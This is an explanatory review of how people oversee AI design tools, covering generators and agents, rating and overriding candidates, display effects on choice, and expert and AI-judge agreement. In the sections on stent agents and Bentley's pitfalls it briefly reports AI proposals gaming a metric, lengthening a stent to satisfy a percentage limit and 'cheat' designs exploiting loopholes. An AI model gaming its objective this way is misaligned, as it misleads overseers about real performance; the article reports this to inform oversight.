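# Human oversight of AI-generated technical designs: how practitioners rate, pin and override model suggestions

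## How AI design tools propose options and where people step in

An AI design tool produces designs for an object, such as a bracket, circuit board, drone, molecule or phone app screen, from a description of what the object must do. Engineers often call this generative design, which Peckham, Hicks and Goudswaard (2024), in *Are generative design tools creative?*, define as a computational approach that uses algorithms to generate designs. The idea began in architecture in the 1970s but became practical for engineers much later, once cloud computing could provide enough computing power and 3D printers could make the odd shapes that resulted. A much-cited example is a General Motors seat bracket. According to Saadi and Yang, in *Generative Design*, the redesigned bracket was 40% lighter and 20% stronger than the original, and one printed piece replaced eight components.

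A simpler example is a bracket that holds a shelf to a wall. It must carry 500 newtons at its outer end without breaking, its two bolt holes must line up with holes already in the wall, and it should weigh as little as possible. Weight is the *objective*, a quantity the tool tries to maximize or minimize. The load and the bolt holes are *constraints*, conditions every acceptable design must meet. Each complete bracket the tool proposes is a *candidate*, and the part of the tool that produces candidates is the *generator*. The *design space* is the set of all brackets the tool could produce. Its size depends on how the tool is set up. Three adjustable dimensions with ten permitted values each give a thousand brackets, while ten thousand small cells that can each be solid or empty give 2^10,000 brackets.

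The same terms apply to objects that have no weight to minimise. *RAC* (2026), a paper on circuit boards and embedded software, formally defines a task as a set of fixed facts, a requirement, a space of possible artefacts and a list of yes-or-no checks. For a circuit board, the fixed facts include the outline, the components' footprints and the connections between components. A candidate is one placement of the parts with one routing of the copper, and it is valid only if it passes every check. The definition does not rank valid boards, so choosing among them requires a further preference.

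### Kinds of generator

A constraint solver looks for designs that satisfy a set of rules. *Scout* (Swearngin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses one to generate phone-screen layouts. The solver gives one variable a value at a time, such as left alignment for a group, checks it against all the rules, and backs up to try another value when a rule fails. After each finished layout, it adds a rule forbidding that layout, so the next search must produce a different one. Scout typically returned 15 layouts of nine elements in under five seconds. *Polymorphic Blocks* (Lin, Ramesh and colleagues) applies a related approach to circuit boards, with rules about properties such as voltage and current.

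An optimiser starts from a candidate and keeps improving its objective. The best-known kind in structural design is topology optimisation, which decides where in a block of space material should go and takes it away where it carries little load. It usually turns the shelf problem round, fixing the amount of material and looking for the stiffest shape. *Diffusion Transformers with Hybrid Conditioning for Structural Optimization* (2026) describes the common method, known as SIMP. The program divides the block into small elements and gives each a density ρ between 0 and 1. An element's stiffness follows a power of its density. With a power of three, a half-dense element costs half the material and gives an eighth of the stiffness, a poor bargain that pushes elements towards full or empty. The problem is then

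minimise C(ρ), subject to total material ≤ V_max,

where C is compliance, the strain energy in the loaded part, which is low when the part is stiff. On each pass the program simulates the part, works out how C would change if each element became slightly denser, and shifts material accordingly. A final threshold clears away the intermediate densities. The search ends at a local minimum, a shape that no small change improves, though a quite different shape might still beat it.

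Trained generative models skip most of this search. Heyrani Nobari, Picard and colleagues (2025), in *Optimize Any Topology*, trained a diffusion model on 2.2 million optimised structures. The model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a description of the loads and supports. On a 256 by 256 grid, it took about half a second, while a conventional optimiser took over a minute. But on problems with fully random loads and supports, 39% of its layouts failed, meaning that they were more than twice as compliant as the optimiser's answer. Ten steps of ordinary optimisation afterwards cut the failures to 16%. A failed layout could look almost the same as a good one, with a little material missing just where a load or support touched it, so a person judging by eye would have had very little visible evidence of the failure.

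The newest generators are language-model agents, which write design files, send them to a simulator, read the results and try again. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a magnesium stent, a small tube of zigzag struts that holds a blood vessel open. The agent could set about 1,650 values in the part's computer-aided design (CAD) model and run 15 simulations of roughly two hours each. The objective was to lower a high percentile of the strain in the struts' bends. The agent reduced it by 32%, and the model calls cost $19. Tosca, an industrial optimiser that reshapes a part's surface in small steps, improved the objective by 10% from the same starting design and then stalled. The researchers acknowledge that an expert might have got a better result from Tosca with a different set-up.

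Agents do less well when they must invent the object from a written request. In *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, Son, Park and colleagues (2026) collected 400 first attempts at engineering briefs by models that newer ones have since replaced. (Finite element analysis is the usual way to simulate stress and bending.) None of the attempts met every requirement. With up to ten attempts and detailed feedback, their longest run satisfied 9 of 50 briefs. Three of those nine mostly needed fixes to missing labels or mass data, not a better structure. In October, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used stronger models and a different test in *Can It Actually Work?*, which asked for working mechanisms such as clamps, winches and alarm clocks. Four leading models between them solved 34 of 46 tasks in simulation, but the best of the four solved only 5 of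 the 15 most complex.

### One cycle, step by step

Saadi and Yang interviewed six designers who used commercial tools for robot frames, car parts, furniture and buildings. All six described the same loop, though the sample is small.

The person first enters the requirements for the shelf bracket, including the objective, material, manufacturing method and loads. They also mark the geometry that every candidate must preserve (the bolt holes) and the zones that material must stay out of, such as room for a screwdriver. They can change all of these inputs, but have no design to look at yet. Many of the numbers are estimates; one designer estimated a load with a quick calculation of mass times acceleration. Some requirements have no input field. Another designer wanted a part that would survive being shaken and thrown off a building, but the tool accepted only static loads, so they entered six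 separate loads for each hole. None of the commercial tools in the study took appearance as a direct input.

The tool then shows the person a selection of the possible designs. Scout's design space contained trillions of layouts, and it showed about 20 at a time, sorted by a score that its developers had written for alignment, balance and element size. In a mechanical design tool, the person sees shapes, can plot their performance, and can run a separate stress analysis on any of them, but usually can't see how the generator arrived at a shape.

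The person can then respond in three basic ways. A *rating* is a judgement of a candidate, given as good or bad, a score, or a choice between two. In Scout, a star saved a layout and a trashcan icon discarded it. A *lock* (or pin) keeps a chosen component or property unchanged while the rest is redesigned. Scout had a "Keep" button for locking properties. If a designer liked a horizontal row of icons, clicking it gave the solver a new rule that the arrangement must be horizontal. An *override* is a decision to edit, replace or reject what the tool proposed, as when one of the six designers doubted that some members were thick enough and thickened them by hand. Tools vary a good deal in how much they let a person control at this point. *TypedSchematics* (2025) criticises highly automated circuit tools for not letting the user choose the pins and wires that join one block to another.

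Then the tool runs again with the changed instructions. Scout drew red stripes over any layout that broke a new rule and, when the designer hovered over one, highlighted the instruction responsible. It tried to repair such layouts with few changes and replaced those it could not repair. The designer could therefore see which layouts an instruction had ruled out, and withdraw it. A conventional topology optimiser has to restart the whole calculation when a load or support changes. The amount of computation each round needs affects how many rounds people do. One of Saadi and Yang's designers went through 37 rounds, while another stopped at five results, partly because each needed a heavy fluid simulation.

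Designers also use these rounds to correct the requirements. One designer noticed only after an early run that some forces were missing from the set-up. When the results are good enough, the designer picks one and refines it. The chosen design need not have the best score. One designer knowingly chose a less efficient part because it would be easier to make.

With an agent, much of this loop runs without anyone watching. No one intervened during the stent sessions, but people had already written the simulation set-up, the objective, the limits and the list of values the agent could change. At the end of a session, the agent reported changes it would have made if the list had allowed them, such as separate widths for the struts' legs. The researchers used these reports to extend the list after the early sessions. Other systems involve people more closely. Users of *pcbGPT* (2026), which drafts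 circuit schematics from written requirements, inspect and compare the drafts and ask for changes by chat. *A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models* (2025) describes an agent that carries a part from concept to optimised shape under human oversight. It lists explicit ways to pass control between person and agent (handoff) and to undo a step (rollback) as future work.

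### Why good optimisation does not remove the need for a person

An optimiser answers the problem it received, and that problem is often incomplete. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Consequence-guided clarification*, show how badly this can go with two springs that share one unit of material. The first spring gets a share x and the second gets 1 − x, a spring's stiffness is the cube of its share, and the forces on them are θ² and (1 − θ)². Compliance is then

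C = θ⁴/x³ + (1 − θ)⁴/(1 − x)³.

For any θ, the best choice is x = θ, which gives C = 1. Suppose the brief doesn't specify θ and the tool assumes 0.5. It then reports an optimum of 1. If the true value is 0.2, the design's compliance is actually 3.29, more than three times what it could have been, and the tool's report gives no sign of this.

They then took 36 incompletely specified structural problems from published papers and listed the plausible ways to complete each one. In 26 problems, the design for the most obvious reading failed under at least one other reading, either by breaking a constraint or by being over 5% more compliant than the best design found for that reading. The count depends partly on how the two researchers encoded the problems. When they put solid material around the possible loading points and dropped readings with a load or support at a single point, the design still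 failed in 20 problems. The rate in practice is unknown because the problems didn't come from real engineering briefs.

In their 2024 review of 15 design tools and methods, Peckham and colleagues found none that analysed or evaluated the problem definition itself. Some newer language-model tools ask the user to confirm loads and supports or to settle open points before starting. This catches gaps that somebody thought to look for, but a badly worded limit is harder to catch. For example, the stent must not shorten much as it expands. In early trials, two of three proposals made the stent longer, which lowers the shortening as a percentage without improving the design. The researchers therefore wrote the limit in millimetres instead.

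The tool's physics is also approximate. To keep each simulation to two hours, Starostina and colleagues left out crimping, the step that squeezes the stent onto its balloon before a surgeon inserts it. They later tested one of the agent's earlier designs in a much slower model of the whole deployment, with a different magnesium alloy. The design's gain was 25% in the quick model but 14% in the full one. It also needed about 16% more force to crimp, and neighbouring tips touched when it was fully squeezed. Neither problem could have appeared in the quick model. Finding the size of the improvement took people who knew what that model omitted. Circuit tools have the same gap. The automatic checks in *pcbGPT* test whether a schematic is consistent and plausible, but do not guarantee that it will work electrically.

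Finally, someone must answer for the result. If the shelf comes down, its owner will want an explanation from whoever approved the bracket, and saying that the optimiser converged explains little. It is therefore worrying that designers do not always understand what they accept. One of Saadi and Yang's interviewees, after adjusting the inputs extensively, said, "I trusted at that point that [the design] was fine." Another rejected a result because a narrow neck in it looked suspicious. Only a test of the part could show whether either was right.

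*Over-reliance* is accepting an AI suggestion that is wrong or worse than what the person would have done, and *under-reliance* is rejecting one that is right or better.

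## How people choose among generated designs

The way a tool presents generated designs can lead to mistakes in choosing among them. An engineer may pick a different bracket from the same twenty depending on whether the tool shows them as pictures, rows of numbers or a ranked list. The number of candidates and how familiar they look may also matter.

### The drone experiment

The most detailed evidence comes from *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (Xu, Martelaro and McComb, 2025), a study of 156 students at a US university. Of these, 29 were drone pilots or hobbyists and 127 were taking a second-year engineering design course. Each student read three briefs and, for each one, chose among drone designs that an AI system had generated from off-the-shelf parts. There were 2 designs for one brief, 8 for another and 16 for the third. One brief, for a fire department, asked for a drone that could hover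 for a long time, carry at least 10 kg of monitoring equipment, climb fast and stay steady in a cross-wind.

For each brief, the students chose the best drone three times: from 3D renderings, from simulated performance figures in a table and chart, and from both together. To mark the answers, the researchers needed to know which drone was best, and they used a scoring method called TOPSIS. It puts every quantity on a common scale and defines two imaginary drones, an ideal one with the best value in the set for each quantity and a worst one with the poorest. Each real drone then gets

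score = d_worst / (d_ideal + d_worst),

where d_worst and d_ideal are its distances from the two imaginary drones. A score near 1 means that the drone is close to ideal. The quantities were hover time, maximum thrust, cost and effective lift (the load a drone can carry on top of its own weight), all with equal weight.

The table gives the share of students who picked the top-scoring drone.

| Candidates | Group | Renderings only | Figures only | Both | Random guessing |
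|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Hobbyists | 14% | 93% | 59% | 50% |
| 2 | Engineering students | 10% | 98% | 66% | 50% |
| 8 | Hobbyists | 3% | 45% | 17% | 12.5% |
| 8 | Engineering students | 1% | 47% | 34% | 12.5% |
| 16 | Hobbyists | 0% | 34% | 17% | 6% |
| 16 | Engineering students | 1% | 43% | 27% | 6% |

Figures beat renderings by a wide margin. The researchers measured the gap with Cohen's d, for which 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.8 a large one. For the engineering students, d was 2.31 with two candidates, 0.90 with eight and 0.83 with sixteen; for the hobbyists, it was 1.92, 0.73 and 0.71, respectively.

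Surprisingly, adding renderings to the figures made people less accurate. This effect was smaller, at 0.63, 0.30 and 0.30 for the engineering students and 0.71, 0.52 and 0.37 for the hobbyists. The hobbyists' result with sixteen drones was not statistically significant. People still did better with both displays than with renderings alone, though for the hobbyists this difference was clear only with two drones.

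Xu and colleagues also gave the task to four aerospace professionals. With figures only, all four picked the top-scoring drone from the pair, three picked it from the set of eight, and one picked it from the set of sixteen. With both displays, one picked it from the pair and none picked it from either larger set. Four people are too few to say much about professionals, but their results didn't contradict the students'.

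### Why the renderings misled people

With renderings alone, people did far worse than if they had guessed, so the pictures must have steered them away from the top-scoring drones. Xu and colleagues call a drone conventional if its propellers sit symmetrically around the body and in the body's plane. From renderings alone, the engineering students chose a conventional drone 90% of the time in the pair, 80% in the set of eight and 87% in the set of sixteen. With numbers alone, they did so 2%, 34% and 11% of the time. With both, the shares were between 34% and 41%.

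All three top-scoring drones happened to be unconventional. One was lopsided, with four propellers at different heights. A preference for ordinary-looking drones therefore always counted as a mistake in this study. If the best drone in each set had looked ordinary, the same preference would have raised people's scores, and the renderings might have seemed helpful.

A familiar-looking drone could still perform poorly. In the set of eight, people choosing from renderings most often picked a plain quadcopter (four propellers). It was the most expensive drone in the set, and the top-scoring drone beat it on all four quantities. Xu and colleagues think many people who had both displays first ruled out the strange-looking drones and then picked the best of the rest. The choices in the set of sixteen fit that account. The favourite was a plain hexacopter (six propellers), which had the longest hover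 time and lowest price of the conventional drones. It got 40 votes from the engineering students, while the top-scoring drone got 34.

### Were the numbers really enough?

The scoring favoured the figures-only display. The table listed hover time and cost, and people could work out effective lift by subtracting a drone's mass from its maximum lift. Only maximum thrust was missing. Nothing that a person could learn from a rendering counted towards the score. Yet participants were told in the instructions that the drones might not work in real life, and were asked to consider factors that the AI had not simulated. Someone who rejected a lopsided drone because of the cross-wind was following the fire department's brief, but was marked wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have judged the drones more realistically than the simulator did.

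The marking also depends on how much each quantity counts, and equal weights are debatable here. For example, the fire department's brief doesn't mention cost, and thrust and lift overlap so much that lifting power makes up about half of the score.

One of the two drones was better on every measure, so it wins however the measures are weighted. It hovered for 429 seconds against the other's 212, could lift 50 kg against 27, cost $657 against $845, and had more thrust. Even so, a third of the engineering students chose the other drone when they could see both the numbers and the renderings. This is the study's strongest evidence that a rendering can outweigh better numbers.

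The larger sets are less clear-cut. In the set of eight, a plain hexacopter hovered two seconds longer than the winner and cost $372 less, but it lost because it could lift only 11 kg, while the winner could lift 45 kg. For a customer with a light camera, the hexacopter would be the better buy. In the set of sixteen, the winner cost $1,584. If the same formula gave cost half of the total weight, it would pick the $806 plain hexacopter that people favoured when they had both displays. But price can't explain why they favoured it, because the table listed the same price when they had only figures, and just 11 of the 127 engineering students chose it then.

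The order of the tasks is another weakness. Xu and colleagues gave half of the engineering students the set of sixteen before the set of eight, which made no significant difference. But they don't report varying the order of the displays, and they describe people's choices as moving from renderings to figures to both. If everyone followed that order, they had all seen the drones before they chose from figures alone. Practice should have improved accuracy, so it can't explain the drop at the end. But people answering the same question a third time may have felt that they were supposed to reconsider.

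The order also matters for the paper's recommendation that designers work from numbers first and bring in renderings later. Participants seem to have done roughly that in their last two choices, and their accuracy fell.

### The case for looking at the design

Bentley (2023) gives nearly the opposite advice in *Six Generative Design Pitfalls to Avoid*. Peter Bentley has worked on generative design for three decades and is a visiting professor at Autodesk, which makes the design program Fusion. He complains that researchers often report their designs' scores without ever looking at the designs. In his experience, the best-scoring design is quite often "nothing more than a cheat, exploiting some loophole". He adds that a design with a terrible score sometimes contains a brilliant idea.

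Such loopholes do occur, as when the early stent proposals exploited a percentage limit. Bentley's own example is harder to interpret. In the 1990s, he had a program evolve the shape of a car in a simulated wind tunnel, and it put two large rabbit ears on the back as a spoiler. He kept the rest of the car, asked for another spoiler and got a neat one. Because he doesn't report how well the ears performed, he may have caught a flaw in the simulation, or he may have rejected a good spoiler because it looked silly, which is the mistake that Xu and colleagues attribute to their participants.

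A rendering can contain information that a table leaves out. In the drone study, the table omitted the number and position of the propellers, and the rods and connectors that held each drone together. The three top-scoring drones had 8, 4 and 12 connectors, while the plain hexacopters that people tended to choose instead had none. More joints mean more assembly and more places for something to work loose. Xu and colleagues mention low maintenance as an example of what a brief might ask for. Preferring the simpler drone could therefore have been sound engineering, even though it earned no points. When people had only renderings, their reasons included stability, reliability and cost as well as symmetry.

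Judging designs by eye also has limits, since the failed layouts from the diffusion model in the previous section looked almost the same as good ones. A more useful picture would show performance on the shape itself. For example, Fusion can colour a part's surface by stress, so an engineer can see whether a thin section is carrying a heavy load. The drone renderings had no annotations, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have made them less useful than the pictures engineers normally work with.

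### How many options, and which ones stand out

Accuracy in the drone study fell as the sets grew, and Xu and colleagues recommend showing fewer designs at once. They cite research suggesting that people can hold only about four objects in visual working memory. The advice is sensible, but the data support it only weakly, because each set had a different brief and different drones. With figures only, the engineering students' accuracy fell from 98% with two drones to 47% with eight, but only the larger set involved a real trade-off. Going from eight drones to sixteen lowered their accuracy by only another four percentage points.

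Bentley gives the same advice from experience. He once offered the artist Gordana Novakovic a program that would evolve blood cells for an installation. When she realised she might have to look through hundreds or thousands of them, she said she would make the cells out of clay. Bentley thinks designers should get a small number of options that would all work, or a few settings they can change without breaking the design.

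The other candidates on the screen can also affect how each one looks. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, showed 50 people grids of eight posters and asked which they liked most. When the posters ranged from very sparse to very busy, people chose one of the middle two 56% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The researchers suggest that people form an impression of the average poster and drift towards it, but acknowledge that people may simply avoid extremes. People may also have chosen the middle posters because they looked better.

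In sets of similar posters, the measured share of middle choices was only 34%, and Chen and Jiao conclude that more variety pushes people towards the centre. That comparison is doubtful because four of the eight posters in each similar set, including some repeats, were at the middle position, but the measure counted only two. It may therefore have missed many middle choices. The posters were also made by hand, and nobody had to build anything from them. If engineers behave the same way, though, they could still settle on the most moderate bracket when a tool shows them a wide range.

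### Narrowing a large set

Most tools help users narrow the set of designs before choosing. Autodesk's *Activity 4*, a Fusion tutorial about a motorcycle part, shows the usual steps. The user sorts the candidates by mass, drags a slider to hide those above about 2 kg, and then keeps only one manufacturing method and one material. A scatter plot of stress against mass helps the user pick a few to compare side by side. For building layouts, Autodesk's *Explore Outcomes of a Generative Design Study* describes a chart with a vertical axis for each quantity and a line across the axes for each candidate. Dragging over part of an axis hides every line that doesn't cross that part.

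A filter removes every design that misses its limit, however narrowly. A $1,500 price limit on the sixteen drones would remove the top-scoring one, which costs $1,584, and the user might never know what the extra $84 would have bought.

*Deep Concept Identification for Generative Design* (2024) addresses the difficulty of choosing among more varied alternatives by using a trained model to sort them into categories. A designer can then compare a few types of bracket, for example, before looking at individual ones. This works only if the categories match differences that matter to the designer.

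A Pareto front removes candidates without anyone having to set a limit or a weight. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The front consists of every candidate that nothing else dominates. If only hover time and cost count, three of the sixteen drones are on the front:

- $540, hovering for 190 seconds
- $646, hovering for 210 seconds
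- $1,584, hovering for 238 seconds

Among these three drones, a longer hover time always costs more. For each of the other thirteen, some drone costs less and hovers longer. If effective lift also counts, the Pareto front grows to seven drones, because a drone with a mediocre hover time can now be on it if it has enough lift.

Bentley criticises research on multi-objective optimisation because of this growth. He says that many researchers work hard to cover the front evenly and then assume they can "just" show all of it to a designer. Real problems usually have more than three or four objectives, and with that many the front can be too big to look through.

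The drone data suggest a more modest use for the Pareto front, as a first filter before anyone sees a picture. Of the pair of drones, only the winner is on the front, so the engineering students who chose the other one would never have seen it. In the set of sixteen, the filter would also have removed the drone that was most popular when people saw only renderings. The risk is losing designs with good qualities that nobody listed as objectives. For example, the filter would remove a part that is slightly heavier but much easier to make, unless ease of manufacture is one of the objectives.

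### Recommended picks

Some tools also recommend particular designs. Fusion gives each candidate a percentage ranking and marks the top four, according to Autodesk's *Recommended outcomes*. Users can change the criteria and their weights. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), which gives general interface advice, similarly suggests listing the most likely option first and, where it makes sense, selecting it by default so that people don't have to read the others.

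That saves time, but it may also change what people choose. The Fusion tutorial ends with two candidates that both meet the manufacturing requirements, and the user picks one because it has much lower stress "and it's recommended". The stress figure describes the part itself, but the recommendation may add no new information, since it summarizes criteria that the user could inspect directly.

The best evidence on defaults in engineering comes from a related task. In *Using framing effects to inform more sustainable infrastructure design decisions*, Shealy, Klotz and colleagues asked 65 engineering professionals to plan a rural redevelopment with Envision, a scorecard for sustainable infrastructure. Half started at zero and earned points, as the scorecard normally works. The others started with points and lost them if their plans fell short. Those who started with points finished with 66%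 of the points, compared with 51% for those who started at zero. Both groups had the same options, so the starting point alone had a sizeable effect. In a similar exercise, *Providing descriptive norms during engineering design*, participants set goals worth 28% more points if they had learned that other designers scored highly, which added to the effect of defaults.

These engineers were setting goals on a scorecard, and losing points may bother people more than ignoring a recommendation does. Neither experiment tested a recommended badge on one of many generated designs, so how strongly such a badge influences people in a tool like Fusion remains unknown. Any ranking depends on its weights. For the sixteen drones, equal weights would put the badge on the $1,584 machine, while giving half the weight to cost would move it to the $806 hexacopter. Users who never open the settings see the recommendation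 based on the default weights.

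## How far experts agree on what is a good design

When an engineer stars one bracket and discards another, a tool can use those ratings to decide what to propose next. This helps only if the ratings contain stable information about the brackets. A rating is mostly noise if the same engineer would choose the other bracket next week, and it may reflect one person's taste if a colleague would choose differently. Personal taste matters more when the bracket is a company's standard part than when it is for a personal project. Researchers therefore measure how well raters agree with each other and how consistently one rater judges the same designs twice.

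### Kappa, or agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can mislead, because even people who answer at random will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of designs on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse.

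Suppose two engineers judge the same 100 brackets as good or bad. Both call 40 of them good and 30 bad. The first engineer alone calls another 20 good, and the second alone calls the remaining 10 good. They agree on 70% of the brackets. But the first engineer calls 60% good and the second calls 50% good, so by chance they would both say "good" 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time and both say "bad" 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time. The expected chance agreement, p_e, is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

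*Assessing the adherence of large language models to clinical practice guidelines* sets out a common scale for kappa, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is fair agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. These labels need care because kappa depends on how often people use each answer. If two engineers each call 90% of the brackets good, they would agree on 82% by chance, so agreeing on 86% gives a kappa of only 0.22. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), AI judges checking research plans for ethical problems agreed more than 90% of the time, but kappa was below 0.25 because nearly all the plans were sound. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappas can't be compared reliably across studies, so differences within one study are more informative.

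Many of the studies below ask people to choose between two designs. If each option wins about half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the observed agreement rate, minus one. Cohen's kappa is for two raters. For larger groups, researchers use similar measures such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which also equal 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

### Chemists choosing molecules

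In *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012) asked 19 chemists to look through about 4,000 fragments (small molecules used as starting points for drugs) and select those they would be willing to develop. At least three-quarters of the chemists agreed on only 8% of the fragments, rejecting 7% and selecting 1%. The chemists accepted 45% of the fragments on average, so harshness doesn't explain why they agreed mostly on rejections.

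Some of the disagreement was about how strict to be. One chemist accepted 7% of the fragments and another accepted 97%. Two people can rank every fragment in the same order and still disagree about whether to accept hundreds of them, because one is stricter.

The chemists' criteria also differed. Kutchukian and colleagues fitted statistical models to each chemist's selections and found that one or two properties, such as size or the arrangement of rings, were usually enough to predict them, though the chemists reported using about eight. Size was the best predictor for one chemist who hadn't listed it. Chemists who relied on the same property could want opposite things. One liked fragments with one or two separate rings and disliked certain structures of three fused rings, while another had the reverse preference. A model with two properties doesn't prove that a chemist ignored the other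 six, because properties often go together. But when the researchers tested their method on simulated choosers, it could identify at least four criteria.

Chemists agreed with their own earlier judgements more than with each other's. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, repeated judgements of 227 fragments by the same chemist averaged 0.52, compared with 0.28 between different chemists.

*Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (Choung, Vianello and colleagues, 2023), a later study at the drug company Novartis, avoided the problem of some raters being stricter than others by having chemists choose between two molecules. In a deliberately vague question, chemists imagined an early search for a drug and picked the compound they would follow up. The study collected over 5,000 answers from 35 chemists.

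The researchers measured agreement only in two preliminary rounds, with 9 and 14 chemists. Fleiss' kappa between chemists was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second, or roughly 70% and 66% raw agreement. When chemists judged the same pair twice, Cohen's kappa between their own answers averaged 0.60 in the first round and 0.59 in the second. One chemist made the same choice on every repeated pair in both rounds, while another had a kappa of only 0.16 in the second. Each round had 20 repeated pairs, so these individual figures are rough.

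After the first round, chemists complained about "plague vs. cholera" pairs, in which both molecules had a known toxic feature, so the researchers filtered out molecules with known problem structures. The filter also ruled out pairs in which only one molecule had such a structure, which should have been easy to agree on. That may partly explain why agreement fell, although the second round also had different pairs and more chemists.

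In the main rounds, only one chemist judged each pair, and the researchers treated the answers from all 35 chemists as if they came from one source. They trained a neural network to score each molecule and convert the difference between two scores into the probability that a chemist would prefer one molecule to the other. The network's AUROC, a measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, rose from 0.60 with 1,000 answers to over 0.74 with 5,000, the full set, and was still rising at that point.

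The model had therefore learned a real pattern in the answers. But if two chemists disagree on about a third of pairs, no single set of scores can predict everyone's choices. The study also did not test whether the preferred molecules went on to make better drugs. The scores separated approved drugs from molecules that a computer had listed systematically, but the drugs were also much larger, which may account for some of the difference in scores.

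### Interface designers choosing and fixing

Taste probably matters more in judging phone screens than in judging molecules. In *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), 20 professional designers compared the same 600 pairs of AI-generated screens. On average, two designers agreed on 62.4% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.248. When they also had to agree on whether a screen was "better" or "much better", agreement fell to 38.6% and kappa to 0.114. One designer almost never used "much better", while another used it for 94% of pairs. A tool that gave strong ratings extra weight would therefore give the second designer's choices much more influence than the first's.

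Designers agreed most on forms, at 72%, and least on login, camera, media player and terms-of-service screens, at 54–57%. Thirteen of them then explained their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. They disagreed over how much information to show, dark versus light backgrounds, decorative images, and whether to show one prominent button or many features. A design brief could settle most of these questions, but the designers had only a description of the screen.

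These disagreements were partly systematic. A model trained on one designer's ratings predicted that designer's choices better than a model trained on twenty times as much data from the whole group. A tool that pools everyone's ratings can therefore lose information useful to each designer.

*Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025) compared choosing with other kinds of feedback. In the study, 21 designers at a large technology company responded to generated screens in four ways. For rankings, they picked the better of two screens. For comments, they wrote criticisms, and for sketches, they marked places on the screen and added notes. A language model then revised the screen in response to the comments or sketches. For direct edits, the designers changed the screen themselves in a drawing program.

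Six researchers then looked at pairs of screens and picked the better one, without knowing which the designer had preferred or improved.

| Feedback | Items collected | Researchers agreed with the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 1,063 | 49.2% |
| Written comments | 152 | 57.3% |
| Sketches | 181 | 63.6% |
| Direct edits | 64 | 76.1% |

The researchers agreed with the rankings no more often than the 50% expected from random guessing. They agreed with direct edits far more often, but each edit took about three and a half minutes, while designers made almost five rankings a minute.

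The comparison favours edits, though. The ranking task showed two different screens, and an automatic scorer had already removed the worst 24 of every 32, so few remaining screens had obvious flaws. Each edited pair showed the same screen before and after a professional had tried to improve it. The 76% figure means that other people could usually see the improvement, not that another designer would have made the same edit. Wu and colleagues give the example of a checkout page where the total is hard to find. One designer might fix this by adding colour and another by moving the total somewhere more prominent. If they had to choose between two generated pages that both hid the total, we would learn nothing about that problem from their answers.

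### Structural parts and AI judges

People can disagree even when they have a written criterion. *TO-Agents* (Stewart, Chen and Ahmed, 2026) describes a system in which language-model agents adjust a topology optimiser's settings until the part has the look a designer asked for, in this case branches like a tree's. The system ran ten times for a phone stand and ten times for a cantilever beam (a beam fixed at one end), producing five designs per run. Four people and an AI judge used the same instructions to score all 100 designs from 1 to 5 for branching complexity.

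| | Phone stands | Beams |
|---|---|---|
| Two people give the same score | 40–66% | 40–46% |
| Kappa between two people | 0.24–0.58 | 0.22–0.32 |
| A person and the AI judge give the same score | 32% | 20% |
| Kappa between people and the AI judge | 0.138 | −0.062 |

Both kinds of agreement were lower for the beams, and the AI judge's agreement with people fell to slightly below chance. Stewart and colleagues think the branching was harder to judge in the beams. They also found that the AI judge gave few extreme scores, with 89% between 2 and 4. For the beams, the most common mismatch was a person giving a 2 and the AI judge giving a 3.

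People and the AI still gave almost identical average scores: 3.15 and 3.04 for the phone stands, and 2.97 and 3.00 for the beams. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because a judge that gave every beam a 3 would match the average just as well. The researchers suggest that the AI could serve as a fifth rater for the phone stands, but its kappa with each person was between 0.12 and 0.16, lower than the kappa between any two people. The range of kappas between people is uncertain, because there were only four of them. The AI was also a fairly small open model, Gemma 3 27B, which is well behind today's best.

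Stronger AI judges have done better on interfaces. In *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), three newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, scored app designs against 22 written criteria. Their scores matched professional designers' preferences in 76.6% of pairs. That is higher than the 62.4% agreement between designers in the study by Peng and colleagues, but it doesn't show that AI judges agree with designers more than designers agree with each other, because many of the *FigmaEval* pairs were probably easy. The app designs came from eleven models of very different quality, the best of which won 78% of its comparisons and the worst 14%.

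AI judges look even better when they rank whole systems. *BrickBench* (2026) tests agents that design toy-brick models. It compared an AI judge's ranking of the agents with one based on 4,080 judgements by 102 people, and the two rankings put 34 of 36 pairs of agents in the same order. Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was therefore (34 − 2) / 36 = 0.89. Each place in such a ranking depends on many judgements, so individual mistakes tend to cancel out, which can't happen when an engineer asks an AI judge about a single bracket.

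### Clear goals and visible flaws

How far experts agree depends on what they are asked to judge, and the best evidence for this comes from people who rated the same material in several ways. In *EduIllustrate* (2026), 20 experts rated 30 illustrated explanations. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was at least 0.80 on whether the logic held together, but only about 0.30 on layout quality and visual consistency. The AI judge's scores also matched the experts' more closely on logic (a correlation of at least 0.80) than on layout and visual consistency (about 0.40). It is easier for an expert to point to a missing step in an argument than to prove that a layout is poor.

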